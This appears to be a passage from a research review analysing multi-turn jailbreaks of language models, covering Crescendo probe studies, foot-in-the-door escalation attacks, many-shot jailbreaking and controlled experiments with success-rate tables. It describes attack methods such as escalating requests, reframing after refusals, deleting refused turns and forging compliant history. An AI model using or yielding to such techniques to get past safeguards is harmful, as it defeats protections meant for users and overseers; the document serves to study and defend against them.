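Some of the same researchers later studied how a model internally represents the harmful text it writes at the end of an attack. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studies two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. One was the standard chat version, and the other had extra training called circuit breakers, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text, sometimes so badly that the output turns to gibberish.

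Across ten harmful objectives, the automated attack succeeded in 64.2% of runs against the standard model and 54.2% against the hardened one. In earlier work by another group, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, so the protection evidently carried over poorly to conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that automated scoring didn't always match their definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand for the detailed analysis.

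A language model turns each token it processes into a list of numbers (4,096 in these models) called the token's representation. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from those numbers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one answer. On tokens held out from training, the probes were 99.7% accurate for the standard model and 99.9% accurate for the hardened one.

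They then gave the final, harmful answer from each attack back to the model with increasing amounts of the conversation before it. They first included only the last request, then the last two turns, and so on back to the beginning. The answer stays the same, so any change in the probe's classification has to come from the preceding text.

The probe tended to classify a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful as more turns were included. The sharpest drop usually came from adding one earlier turn, though one of the five attacks didn't follow that pattern. With the whole conversation included, the harmful answer looked more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the harmful share rose substantially. They suggest that no single message carries an explicit sign of harm, so the model stays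 in a "benign" region from turn to turn and still treats the last answer as benign.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness between its training examples and the attack conversations. The probes were trained only on single exchanges, so any long history might shift the results away from the "harmful" examples. The study can't rule out this effect of context accumulation because it has no control conversation of equal length on a harmless topic, such as gardening. It also includes no failed attacks to compare with its five successful ones. If failed attacks looked equally benign, the representation would not explain the success.

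The probes' accuracy may also be overstated. The researchers seem to have split the data by token rather than by answer, so tokens from the same answer could appear in both the training and test sets.

### A misread request or a bad character?

The detective chatbot could name the murderer in two ways. It could act like a critic who believes the conversation is about literature and reveals the ending without thinking of it as a spoiler. Or it could act like a gossip who knows it's a spoiler and doesn't care, as the Waluigi would. A probe for spoilers should give a low reading for the critic and a high one for the gossip. Bullwinkel and colleagues' readings resemble the critic's, so if the probe works as intended, they favour task framing over a knowingly bad character.

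The persona account could still explain a low reading if the new character is careless rather than villainous. A model that had moved from a careful persona to a careless one, such as someone who has never thought spoilers mattered, might represent the same content as less harmful because the careless character sees it that way. I don't think the probe can settle this, because it was trained to classify content and doesn't measure who is speaking. Settling it requires a separate measurement of the persona, such as the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues.

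Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed the markers that show which turns were the assistant's and passed the whole conversation to the model as one user message. The probe readings were nearly identical, and four of the five attacks still worked on the hardened model. On the persona account, earlier answers should lose some of their force when presented as the user's text, but here they didn't. However, the merged text still reads as a dialogue in which someone keeps answering, and a model could take up that role without the markers.

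The other experiment hid the model's earlier answers while it processed the final one, but left the user's messages visible. For some attacks this raised the harmful share, so the model's own answers had been pulling the reading towards benign. For others it made much less difference, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence there. Self-conditioning therefore seems to contribute to Crescendo in some cases and matter little in others, which weakens any explanation that treats the model's own lapses as the main cause.

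### Multi-turn attacks on the models of 2026

Success rates are mostly not comparable across studies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, does not directly compare published multi-turn rates because the studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. It also asks researchers to report whether they reset the conversation between trials. High rates are still easy to find. The benchmark *MultiBreak* (2026) reports success rates above 88% on all five of its target models under one judge and above 78% under another, when it allows ten tries. But its targets include GPT-4.1-mini and open models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which are not current frontier models.

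*ADVERSA* (2026) tested three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in five conversations each. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and three of those jailbreaks happened in the first round, before there was any history to build on. The sample is too small to rank the models, and Gemini may be less resistant than it looked because the attacking model refused to attack it three times.

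In the remaining success, GPT-5.2 refused outright in the first round and complied in the second, after the attacker reframed the request. On the persona account, the refusal should have made the next answer safer. The reframing explains the reversal more naturally, although this is a single case.

Two larger tests cover jailbreaks in general, so they provide little evidence about escalation specifically. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The strongest family succeeded on 8.8% of requests against Claude Fable 5.1, 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found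 none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, includes both single-turn and multi-turn results. The model's answers to risky single requests about suicide and self-harm were harmless 99.3% of the time. In multi-turn tests on the same subject, it responded appropriately in 60% of cases, with a margin of error of 14 points. On election-related requests, it scored 99.67% in single-turn tests and 90% in multi-turn tests.

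These gaps shouldn't be attributed to escalation. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, though that alone can't explain the self-harm result. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of going wrong, about 93% of ten-reply conversations would still have no bad replies. The standards also differ, since "appropriate" is a higher bar than "harmless". For example, Anthropic's reviewers objected to answers that discouraged self-harm but acknowledged that it can bring relief. And a person in distress isn't working towards a forbidden answer, as an attacker is.

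The card's more informative comparison is between results with and without the standing instructions that Anthropic places at the start of every claude.ai conversation. With the instructions, the self-harm figure rose from 60% to 94%. They evidently kept their influence over several turns, which counts against a strong version of context accumulation. The election figure barely changed, at 90% without the instructions and 88% with them.

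Newer models have narrowed the gap in election tests, where another AI model plays a user who tries over several messages to get Claude to break the rules. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that, with no standing instructions, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, responded appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5.

The failures Anthropic describes in its models sound like task framing. The September card reports that in some multi-turn child-safety tests, the model accepted an academic or protective framing and gave operational detail, though Anthropic judged the detail no more useful to an offender than existing protective literature. In an election test, the model kept declining a request that the user had reframed several times, but while declining, it described in prose how the task could be done. A yes-or-no judge could score that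 answer either way. An improvement in Claude Sonnet 5 also fits task framing. Anthropic's June 2026 card notes that this model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation, which would help if the main danger were misreading where a conversation is heading.

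## Foot-in-the-door attacks: the same request with and without earlier turns

Russinovich and Salem compared Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique, and other researchers have since based attacks on that technique and named them after it. The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser described the effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). Their first experiment had controls that most studies of language models lack.

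### The effect in people

Freedman and Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked each to let five or six men spend two hours in her home listing her household products. Among women with no earlier contact, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days before. The rate was 28% among women who had only heard the caller describe the organisation, and 33% among those who had agreed to answer the soap questions but were never asked them. The earlier call had little effect unless the woman had answered the questions.

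In the second experiment, a visitor asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed if this was the first contact, compared with 76% of those whom an earlier visitor had asked to display a small sign about safe driving. When the earlier request was for a different cause, a different kind of favour, or both, 47% to 48% agreed. The second request came about two weeks after the first, from a different person.

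Because the effect spread to unrelated causes, Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a favour come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Psychologists call this self-perception. The persona account is similar, and both predict that the change will carry over to unrelated requests.

*The safe-driving sign study*, a post on the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning's psychology blog, points out that the figures include people who turned down the small request. They therefore measure the effect of being asked, not of agreeing. Including these people is a limitation, but it also avoids selection bias, since agreeable people would tend to say yes both times anyway.

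If self-perception theory is right, an act with an obvious outside cause should influence later behavior less, because it reveals less about the person. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some people a dollar to sign a petition on homelessness. These people were less likely than unpaid signers to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they agreed less often to help with a food drive. Under the persona account, insecure code written on request should likewise reveal less about the model and shift its persona less.

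Snyder and Cunningham tested self-perception after both compliance and refusal in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They asked some people to answer eight survey questions, which nearly anyone would do, and others to answer 50, which they expected people to refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30. Those who had granted the small request complied more than people contacted only once, and those who had refused the large one complied less.

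Later work found a much weaker effect than Freedman and Fraser did. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the existing experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If about half of people comply overall, that means roughly 58% comply after a small request and 42% without one. The equivalent correlation is about 0.32 for Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment and about 0.59 for their strongest result with the sign. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the original procedure in two countries. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either.

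Psychologists also disagree about the explanation. If self-perception were the cause, a more demanding first favour should have a larger effect, but Dillard and colleagues did not find this. They also found that the technique only works for good causes. Burger (1999) concluded in a review, *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, that several processes operate together, including self-perception, conformity and the wish to be consistent. So even in people, a rise in compliance after a small favour doesn't establish that their self-image has changed.

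### An attack named after the effect

*Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated escalation attack based on this idea. The tool writes and sends a series of requests that escalates from a mild version to the forbidden one. If the model's answer falls short of a request, the tool can have the model revise it before moving on. As in Crescendo, the tool deletes refused turns. The attack's average success rate was 94% on one public benchmark and 91% on another. The seven target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and five small open models, all from 2024 or earlier.

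Weng and colleagues think the model's own responses draw it step by step away from its trained behaviour, which they call self-corruption. One piece of evidence is that the answers become more harmful at every step. But the tool also writes a more harmful request at every step, so a model with no memory that answered each request as worded would show the same rise.

The paper also examines the internal workings of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 forbidden goals and six requests per goal. It takes lists of safety-related and harm-related words, finds how the model represents each list, and sorts the words of each request into safe, harmful or neutral. Over the six steps, the similarity between the model's internal representations of the safe and harmful groups rose from 0.15 to 0.62. The model's attention to the harmful words, meaning the weight it gives them when computing its reply, fell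 from 0.30 to almost nothing between the first and second steps.

For the output, Weng and colleagues computed an alignment score, which is the average of three numbers:

- whether the model refused
- how far its next-word scores favoured safe words over harmful ones
- how different its answer was from the final harmful answer

The score fell over the conversation. The internal change came before the answers changed, which they interpret as an early breakdown in the model's defences.

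However, the difference from the final answer has to shrink as the requests approach the final one, and it is zero at the last step because the measure compares the answer with itself. The preference for safe words is more informative. It fell from 0.55 to 0.43 around the middle of the sequence, but this lowered the average by only 0.04.

A deeper problem is that every step uses a different request, so the internal measurements could reflect the wording of the requests rather than the effect of earlier turns. A fair comparison would also give the model the sixth request in a new conversation and check whether its internal activity differs. Weng and colleagues call their analysis of self-corruption preliminary. It describes how a model processes a series of increasingly harmful requests, but doesn't show that the model's own answers corrupted it.

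### What removing parts of the attack shows

Weng and colleagues come closer to testing the role of the model's answers in their ablations, which remove parts of the tool. Two of these parts push the model's answers further towards the forbidden content, and a third rewords the requests. Removing the two parts that work on the answers lowered the success rate from 98% to 63% against Llama 3 8B, but only from 92% to 91% against Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the rewording as well lowered the rates to 59% and 75%.

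So the model's own answers seem to matter a lot in one model and hardly at all in its close relative. Even the 35-point drop is ambiguous, because working on the answers also lets the tool send the model extra requests. The ablations measure the gain from making the model's earlier answers more compliant, but they can't show what would happen without those answers, because every version of the attack kept them in the conversation.

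Another test kept only some of the earlier requests and always included the final one. For the same number of earlier requests, the attack succeeded more often when they came from the end of the sequence than from the beginning. This counts against context accumulation, since both histories have the same number of turns. Persona shift and task framing can both explain the result, because later answers are more out of character for the assistant and also make the final request a smaller step.

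Weng and colleagues also took the finished conversations from attacks on one model and gave them to other models, which hadn't written the answers in them. Conversations from Llama 3.1 succeeded against three other models 70% to 76% of the time. These models differ from Freedman and Fraser's subjects, who had actually done the first favour. If a conversation produces compliance in a model that took no part in it, the effect comes from the text, and the model needn't have "committed" to anything. The persona account is consistent with this, because it counts forged answers as well as the model's own.

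### The same final message, with and without history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Automating Deception*, a NeurIPS workshop paper. They had GPT-5 write 1,500 conversations of five user messages each, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 asking for offensive content. In one condition, they sent the five messages in order and let the model being tested answer each. In the other, they sent only the fifth message, unchanged, in a new conversation.

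The messages were fixed in advance, so no tool could reword them after a refusal or delete refusals from the record. Each condition also had one final request, which rules out a gain from repeated asking. The difference between the conditions is therefore an effect of the history. The table gives the ASR for each model, with the change in percentage points.

| Model | Illegal activities: with history | Without | Change | Offensive content: with history | Without | Change |
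|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5% | 0.7% | +32.8 | 97.4% | 88.0% | +9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4% | 27.4% | +32.0 | 66.0% | 73.8% | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 28.9% | +15.0 | 84.6% | 78.8% | +5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.1% | 11.6% | +12.5 | 68.2% | 78.8% | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.4% | 11.8% | +2.6 | 80.8% | 71.2% | +9.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7% | 0.1% | +1.6 | 1.0% | 0.6% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 1.3% | −1.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

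For requests about illegal activities, including the earlier turns raised the attack success rate by an average of 19 points for the five OpenAI models and by less than two points for Claude 3 Haiku. It did not raise the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If earlier turns affected every model in the same way, the gains should be more alike. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the companies' safety training handles context differently. But the gains also vary a lot among OpenAI's models. GPT-5 nano's gain was within the margin of error, while GPT-4o's was 32 points.

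For offensive content, including the earlier turns raised the attack's success rate on the OpenAI models by about one point on average, but lowered it for GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's drop is well outside the margin of error, and a general tendency for compliance to lead to more compliance would not produce it.

The offensive-content figures are hard to interpret, though, because the judge followed crude rules. It counted an answer as a success if it contained quotation marks or the double asterisks that chatbots use for bold type, on the assumption that such an answer was the article the user had requested. One answer counted as a success was a fictional account that opened with a statement that it was not an endorsement. These rules may be why OpenAI's models score 71% to 88% with no earlier turns, which leaves little room for an increase.

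The check on the judge is also less reassuring than its reported 98% agreement with human raters suggests. Kumarappan and Mujoo report four false alarms and two misses, which implies that about 300 answers were checked and only about 34 of them (11%) were successes. In the full results, nearly a third of the answers were successes, so the human raters seem to have seen an unusually easy sample.

### Immune models, or models at the floor?

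Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused almost everything, with or without the earlier turns. When a model's compliance starts near zero, earlier turns can change its tendencies considerably without producing many successful attacks. The small differences in percentage points therefore don't show on their own that these models ignore context.

The effect of earlier turns can also be measured in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, as in the Waluigi arithmetic. On illegal activities, history multiplied GPT-4o's odds of complying by about 4, Claude 3 Haiku's by about 17 and GPT-4o mini's by about 70. By this measure, the "resistant" Claude model was affected more than GPT-4o. Claude's figure is very uncertain, because it complied once in 1,000 conversations without history and 17 times with it. Even so, the ranking of the models depends on the scale used. Gemini's odds fell, from 13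 successes in 1,000 to two, so Gemini is better evidence than Claude of real variation between models.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of human persuasion on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in 126,000 conversations. They asked the models for help with making controlled drugs. To avoid a floor effect, they ran a pilot to choose drugs for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. In the test of one principle, which they call commitment, the model first grants an easier, related request. Averaged over the three models, compliance with the target request was 83% after the easier request and 47% without it, and it rose in each model.

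Later models from the two families that looked immune respond to an earlier turn when the request is one they sometimes grant. This doesn't prove that the older models would have done so too. The earlier turn was also of a different kind, because most of the opening questions in Kumarappan and Mujoo's conversations ask for ordinary facts that any assistant would supply, so answering them isn't a small version of the forbidden act. The persona account predicts almost no shift from such answers, yet GPT-4o mini's ASR rose by 33 points. Task framing explains the rise more easily, because the opening questions make the last one look like part of an inquiry. The last message gives an innocent reason for the request in both conditions, so the gain must come from something the history adds to that reason.

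### Did compliance cause compliance?

Meincke and colleagues' treatment comes closest to Freedman and Fraser's, because the model has already done a smaller favour of the same sort. They suggest that models learn from their training text the human habit of following through on commitments, and call such tendencies "parahuman". If models simply copied how people behave, the effect should be small and limited to good causes, but the treatment produced a 36-point gain on a request for drug synthesis. Models might instead have learned from fiction and dialogue, where characters are more consistent than real people, but the experiment doesn't test that.

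The experiment also does not separate commitment from other effects of the earlier turn. In the example Meincke and colleagues give, the comparison is a direct request with no earlier turn. The treated conversation adds an act of compliance, but also a second question, more text and a worked answer on a closely related subject. In the detective example, a chatbot that has just explained the ending of one novel has a precedent for explaining another, but the conversation is also now about endings and contains an answer to imitate.

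*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) included a control of the kind Freedman and Fraser used. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 60 requests for a negative opinion about some class of institutions, ten times each per condition. These requests are far milder than those in the attack studies, but models sometimes decline them. In one condition, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject. This lowered compliance with the opinion request in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 46% to 11.5%.

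An earlier answer can therefore make a model less willing, and a new conversation isn't a neutral baseline. Meincke and colleagues' comparison would understate the effect of prior compliance if a harmless question also lowered compliance with their drug requests, and overstate it if the question raised compliance, as the opening questions did for GPT-4o mini. The existing results don't show the direction of the error, because it depends on the model and the request.

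Jordan's main experiment began with a request meant to be refused, much as Snyder and Cunningham's did with people. The user first asked for an extreme version of the opinion, which the model nearly always declined, and then for the milder target version. Compliance with the target request rose from 29.3% to 65.8% for Claude Opus 5 and fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Gemini's result fits self-perception theory, which predicts that a model that has just refused will be more likely to refuse again.

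The gain on Opus 5 is as large as the one Meincke and colleagues attribute to commitment, and it followed a refusal. Earlier turns can therefore have a large effect without earlier compliance or any lapse from the assistant persona. Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy its last answer stated. If it declined because nobody can rank institutions objectively, it can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself. On this account, the effect depends on what the earlier answer said, and the model's character can stay the same.

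This carries over to jailbreaks only to a limited extent. Jordan tested requests that models had refused in public benchmarks, and most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model complied significantly more after a prior refusal, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Models might treat dangerous requests more consistently than matters of opinion, and prior compliance might have a different effect from prior refusal.

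None of these experiments varies the model's compliance while keeping everything else the same. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's conversations, for instance, the history added user messages, answers and length all at once. The experiments also don't test whether prior compliance carries over to an unrelated request, as Freedman and Fraser did when they asked people who had supported one cause to put up a sign for another.

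## Conversations of equal length with and without escalation

The conversation history in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment added several factors, including length. Length is the easiest of these to vary alone, and varying it tests the accumulation hypothesis.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaks, which put the real request after a long series of invented examples of compliance, depend heavily on length. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answer as a malevolent character would.

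The effect grows smoothly with the number of examples, n. If P is the probability of a particular harmful reply, then on average

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K.

C sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, α sets how quickly examples make it likelier, and K is the limit the curve approaches. With invented values of C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the reply has a probability of 0.005% after one example, 8% after 16 and 54% after 256. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves −log P. A test with only a handful of examples would appear to show no effect.

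Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve, a power law, when the examples were quiz questions unrelated to safety. They suspect that the attack uses in-context learning, the model's general ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Post-training made harmful replies less likely at the start but did not reduce how quickly added examples made them more likely. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law for a later model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

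A many-shot prompt is long, but it is a poor example of context accumulation because its effect depends on the content of its examples. In one test, Anil and colleagues requested deceptive material after examples from other categories of harm. Examples about discrimination alone had no effect, while the same number of examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

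The persona account can explain this, because an assistant that helps with every kind of harm probably has no scruples, while one that helps with a single kind might only have a blind spot. An escalation attack stays on one subject, so its history resembles the narrow set of examples, and any shift of persona it causes might also stay on that subject. That would weaken the test of whether compliance carries over to an unrelated forbidden topic, because neither a narrow change of persona nor an accepted framing would carry over.

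Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, compared examples on single topics with a mixed set and, unlike Anil and colleagues, found no consistent advantage for the mixture. They suggest that the results may differ because they took their examples from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones.

### Bayesian models of the evidence in a context

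A power law describes the growth without explaining it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for it by assuming that the model considers several possible tasks and updates their weights by Bayes' rule after each example. Nardo, and Wolf and colleagues, apply the same idea to characters instead of tasks. Arora and colleagues tested their formula on small models they had trained on artificial data. Given only the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of about 5% of the average value, against 6% for the power law. When fitted to the whole curve, all the formulas did about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model works this way.

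The Bayesian formula has the advantage of interpretable parameters. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training and concluded that post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made it harder for examples to revive that behaviour.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied the idea to personas directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered personality questions as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would, for instance. Then they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same character. In their model, the log-odds of the persona after N examples are

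b + γ × N^(1−α),

where b is the log-odds at the start, γ is the strength of the evidence and α makes later examples count for less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. The persona starts with a probability of 0.25%, which rises to 5% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 95% after 36. Most of the change happens within a fairly short stretch, so a small addition to the context can have a sudden effect.

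Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. Steering moved the whole curve left or right, as a change in b would. On held-out data, their predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. They could also predict how many examples would make the new persona more likely than the default.

This is strong evidence that examples in the context add up roughly as the persona account assumes, but weaker evidence that the model's persona is changing. A similar curve fitted a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news, and a model can learn to write "neutral" instead of "positive" without taking on a new character.

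The experiments also provide no evidence for or against a ratchet, which depends on how a model returns to its default persona. Every example pointed towards the target persona, so the curve describes only the shift away from the default.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, include evidence in both directions. They studied models that accept images as well as text, and assume that such a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. If a context has k examples and a share r of them are harmful, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

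log(λ/(1 − λ)) + k × (r × A − (1 − r) × B).

Here λ is the starting probability of the harmful mode, A is the average evidence for that mode from a harmful example, and B is the average evidence against it from a benign one. In a Waluigi-type ratchet, B is much smaller than A. With the invented figures from the Waluigi example, A is about 5.7 and B about 0.36, and the two balance when about 6% of the examples are harmful. A longer context makes the harmful mode more likely above that share and less likely below it.

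So length can have opposite effects in this model, depending on content. Zhang and colleagues report that, with the number of examples fixed, attacks on several models succeeded more often as the share of harmful examples rose. Their benign examples are answers that reinforce safe behaviour, such as refusals, so the result doesn't show how much effect ordinary conversation, about gardening for example, would have.

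Their evidence for exactly two modes is less convincing. They recorded the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, under different sets of examples, and found that two clusters described it better than one, three or four. But they chose the sets themselves, and the clusters may reflect only which kind of example the prompt contained.

All of this evidence involves dozens or hundreds of examples, while an escalation attack usually takes ten turns or fewer. On Claude 2.0, five blatant examples had no effect. If the model's own partly compliant answers shift its persona within a few turns, each answer must affect it far more than an invented example does.

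### Escalation against repetition

Li and colleagues tested whether attacks in short conversations succeed because of how the turns are organised or because turns accumulate. In one experiment, they sent 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark to four models in three ways. In the direct condition, the attacker made each request once. In the repetition condition, the attacker reworded the request slightly after each refusal and tried again, up to ten times. In the escalation condition, the attacker used Weng and colleagues' foot-in-the-door tool, also for up to ten turns. A request counted as a success if a judge model rated any reply at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness.

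| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition scored two to six points higher than a single request, which is within the noise for 100 requests. Escalation scored 35 to 59 points higher than repetition. The comparison favours repetition in one respect, because the attacker in the repetition condition made the full request up to ten times and needed only one harmful reply.

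However, the repetition condition is a flawed control for length. When a model keeps refusing, its refusals build up in the conversation, whereas Weng and colleagues' tool deletes them from the escalating conversations. The accumulated refusals may restrain the model, as they seemed to in the Crescendo tests, and so cancel out any weakening caused by length.

The two kinds of conversation probably differ in length too. Li and colleagues describe them as comparable in length, but the comparison is by number of turns. A refusal often takes a sentence or two and a compliant answer several paragraphs, so a conversation with ten refusals may contain far fewer tokens than one with ten compliant answers.

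If every request had an independent 12% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed for 72% of the requests, but the actual figure for GPT-4o was 18%. GPT-4o may grant a few of the requests every time and the rest never, in which case repetition makes no difference. Or the refusals already in the conversation may make further refusals more likely. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat each request in new conversations as well as within one.

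The experiment still rules out the simplest form of the accumulation hypothesis, that any ten turns weaken refusals. It does not show whether ten turns in which the model never refuses would weaken later refusals.

### Rising, mild and shuffled questions

Li and colleagues' other test used seven small open models and 50 harmful requests from a different benchmark. Before each request, the attacker asked a series of questions from a dataset that labels questions by how malicious they are. Every condition had the same number of turns. In the rising condition, each question was more malicious than the one before. In the repeated-mild condition, the attacker kept reusing questions with low labels. In the random condition, the questions covered the whole range of labels in random order.

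| Model | Rising order | Repeated mild questions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues write that rising order was strongest on all seven models. In their figures, however, it tied with repeated mild questions on the two Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. It led the mild questions by two requests out of 50 on Qwen2 and by four on ChatGLM. Its lead over mild questions is large enough to rule out chance comfortably only on Llama-3 and Gemma-2.

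In all three ties, the average harmfulness score is also identical to two decimal places. Tied success rates are unsurprising when nearly every attack succeeds, but separate runs are unlikely to match this closely on harmfulness scores too, so the published figures may contain an error.

The results for mild questions seem at first to support accumulation. On five of the seven models, conversations that never escalated worked as well or nearly as well as escalating ones. Li and colleagues also report how much each condition gained, and these gains imply that Qwen2 started from zero. If that starting rate is for requests with no auxiliary questions, mild questions alone raised Qwen2's rate from 0% to 96%.

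But mild questions do more than lengthen a conversation, because they come from a dataset of malicious questions and the model still complies with them. In the detective example, this would be like repeatedly asking for small hints about the ending, which is a shallower version of the attack. The persona account can explain the effect, because each hint is a small lapse. The framing account can too, because a run of answered questions makes the next one look acceptable. The near-ties therefore show that steady escalation is often unnecessary, but not that length alone is enough.

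How closely the auxiliary questions relate to the final request also matters. If the attacker samples them without regard to the request's subject, no single story connects them, and a general loosening of the model's standards would explain its compliance better than task framing.

Comparing rising with random order is a cleaner test because both conditions have the same number of turns and the same range of questions. If accumulation explained the effect, there would be no difference between them. The rising order led by 72 points on both Vicuna models and by 34 on Llama-3, so length can't be the whole explanation for those models. The gap was only six points on Qwen2 and Gemma-2, and there was none on Mistral.

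Mild questions fell clearly behind only on Llama-3 and Gemma-2, and the two models responded differently to random order. On Gemma-2, random order did nearly as well as rising order, so including harsher questions mattered but their timing made little difference. This fits the simple Waluigi calculation, in which order makes no difference. On Llama-3, random order did no better than mild questions, so harsher questions helped only after milder ones, perhaps because early harsh ones drew refusals. These results are only suggestive, since they come from two models with 50 requests per condition.

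### Harmless talk of equal length

Neither experiment includes the most direct control for accumulation, which would be an equally long conversation about a harmless, unrelated topic such as gardening, with no refusals, lapses or cover story.

A full version of the test would compare four histories before the same final request:

- no earlier turns
- a conversation about gardening
- harmless questions on the subject of the request
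- an escalation

Comparing a conversation about gardening with no history would measure the effect of length. Comparing it with harmless questions on the attack's subject would measure the effect of topic, and any further effect of escalation would be due to the partly compliant answers and the rising requests. The final request would have to make sense on its own, so many Crescendo conversations could not be used as they stand. For example, "write an essay about those alibis" would make no sense after a conversation about gardening.

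Kim and colleagues came close to this control, but they used prompts instead of live conversations. They chose 50 requests that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o all refused when asked directly. Before each request they placed up to 128,000 tokens of harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs, ordinary prose or meaningless filler. On Llama models, attacks succeeded at least as often after harmless pairs as after harmful ones, and prose and filler gave similar results. They conclude that the length of the context is the main factor.

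That is the best evidence for accumulation, but it has two limits. First, most of the tests began with a malicious instruction, which is itself a jailbreak, so they show how length changes the effect of that instruction. A plain conversation contains no such instruction. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction with harmful examples, the models mostly resisted until the context approached its maximum length, and an escalation attack ends long before that. Second, success rates under malicious instructions rose, fell and rose again as the context grew, whereas simple accumulation should make them rise steadily.

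The other limit is that harmless examples did not outperform harmful ones in every version of the model. Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where harmful examples led to more successful attacks than harmless ones, as the Bayesian models predict. The pattern reversed only in the post-trained version. Meta had trained that version to resist many-shot attacks, so harmless context may look powerful by comparison partly because this training made harmful examples less effective.

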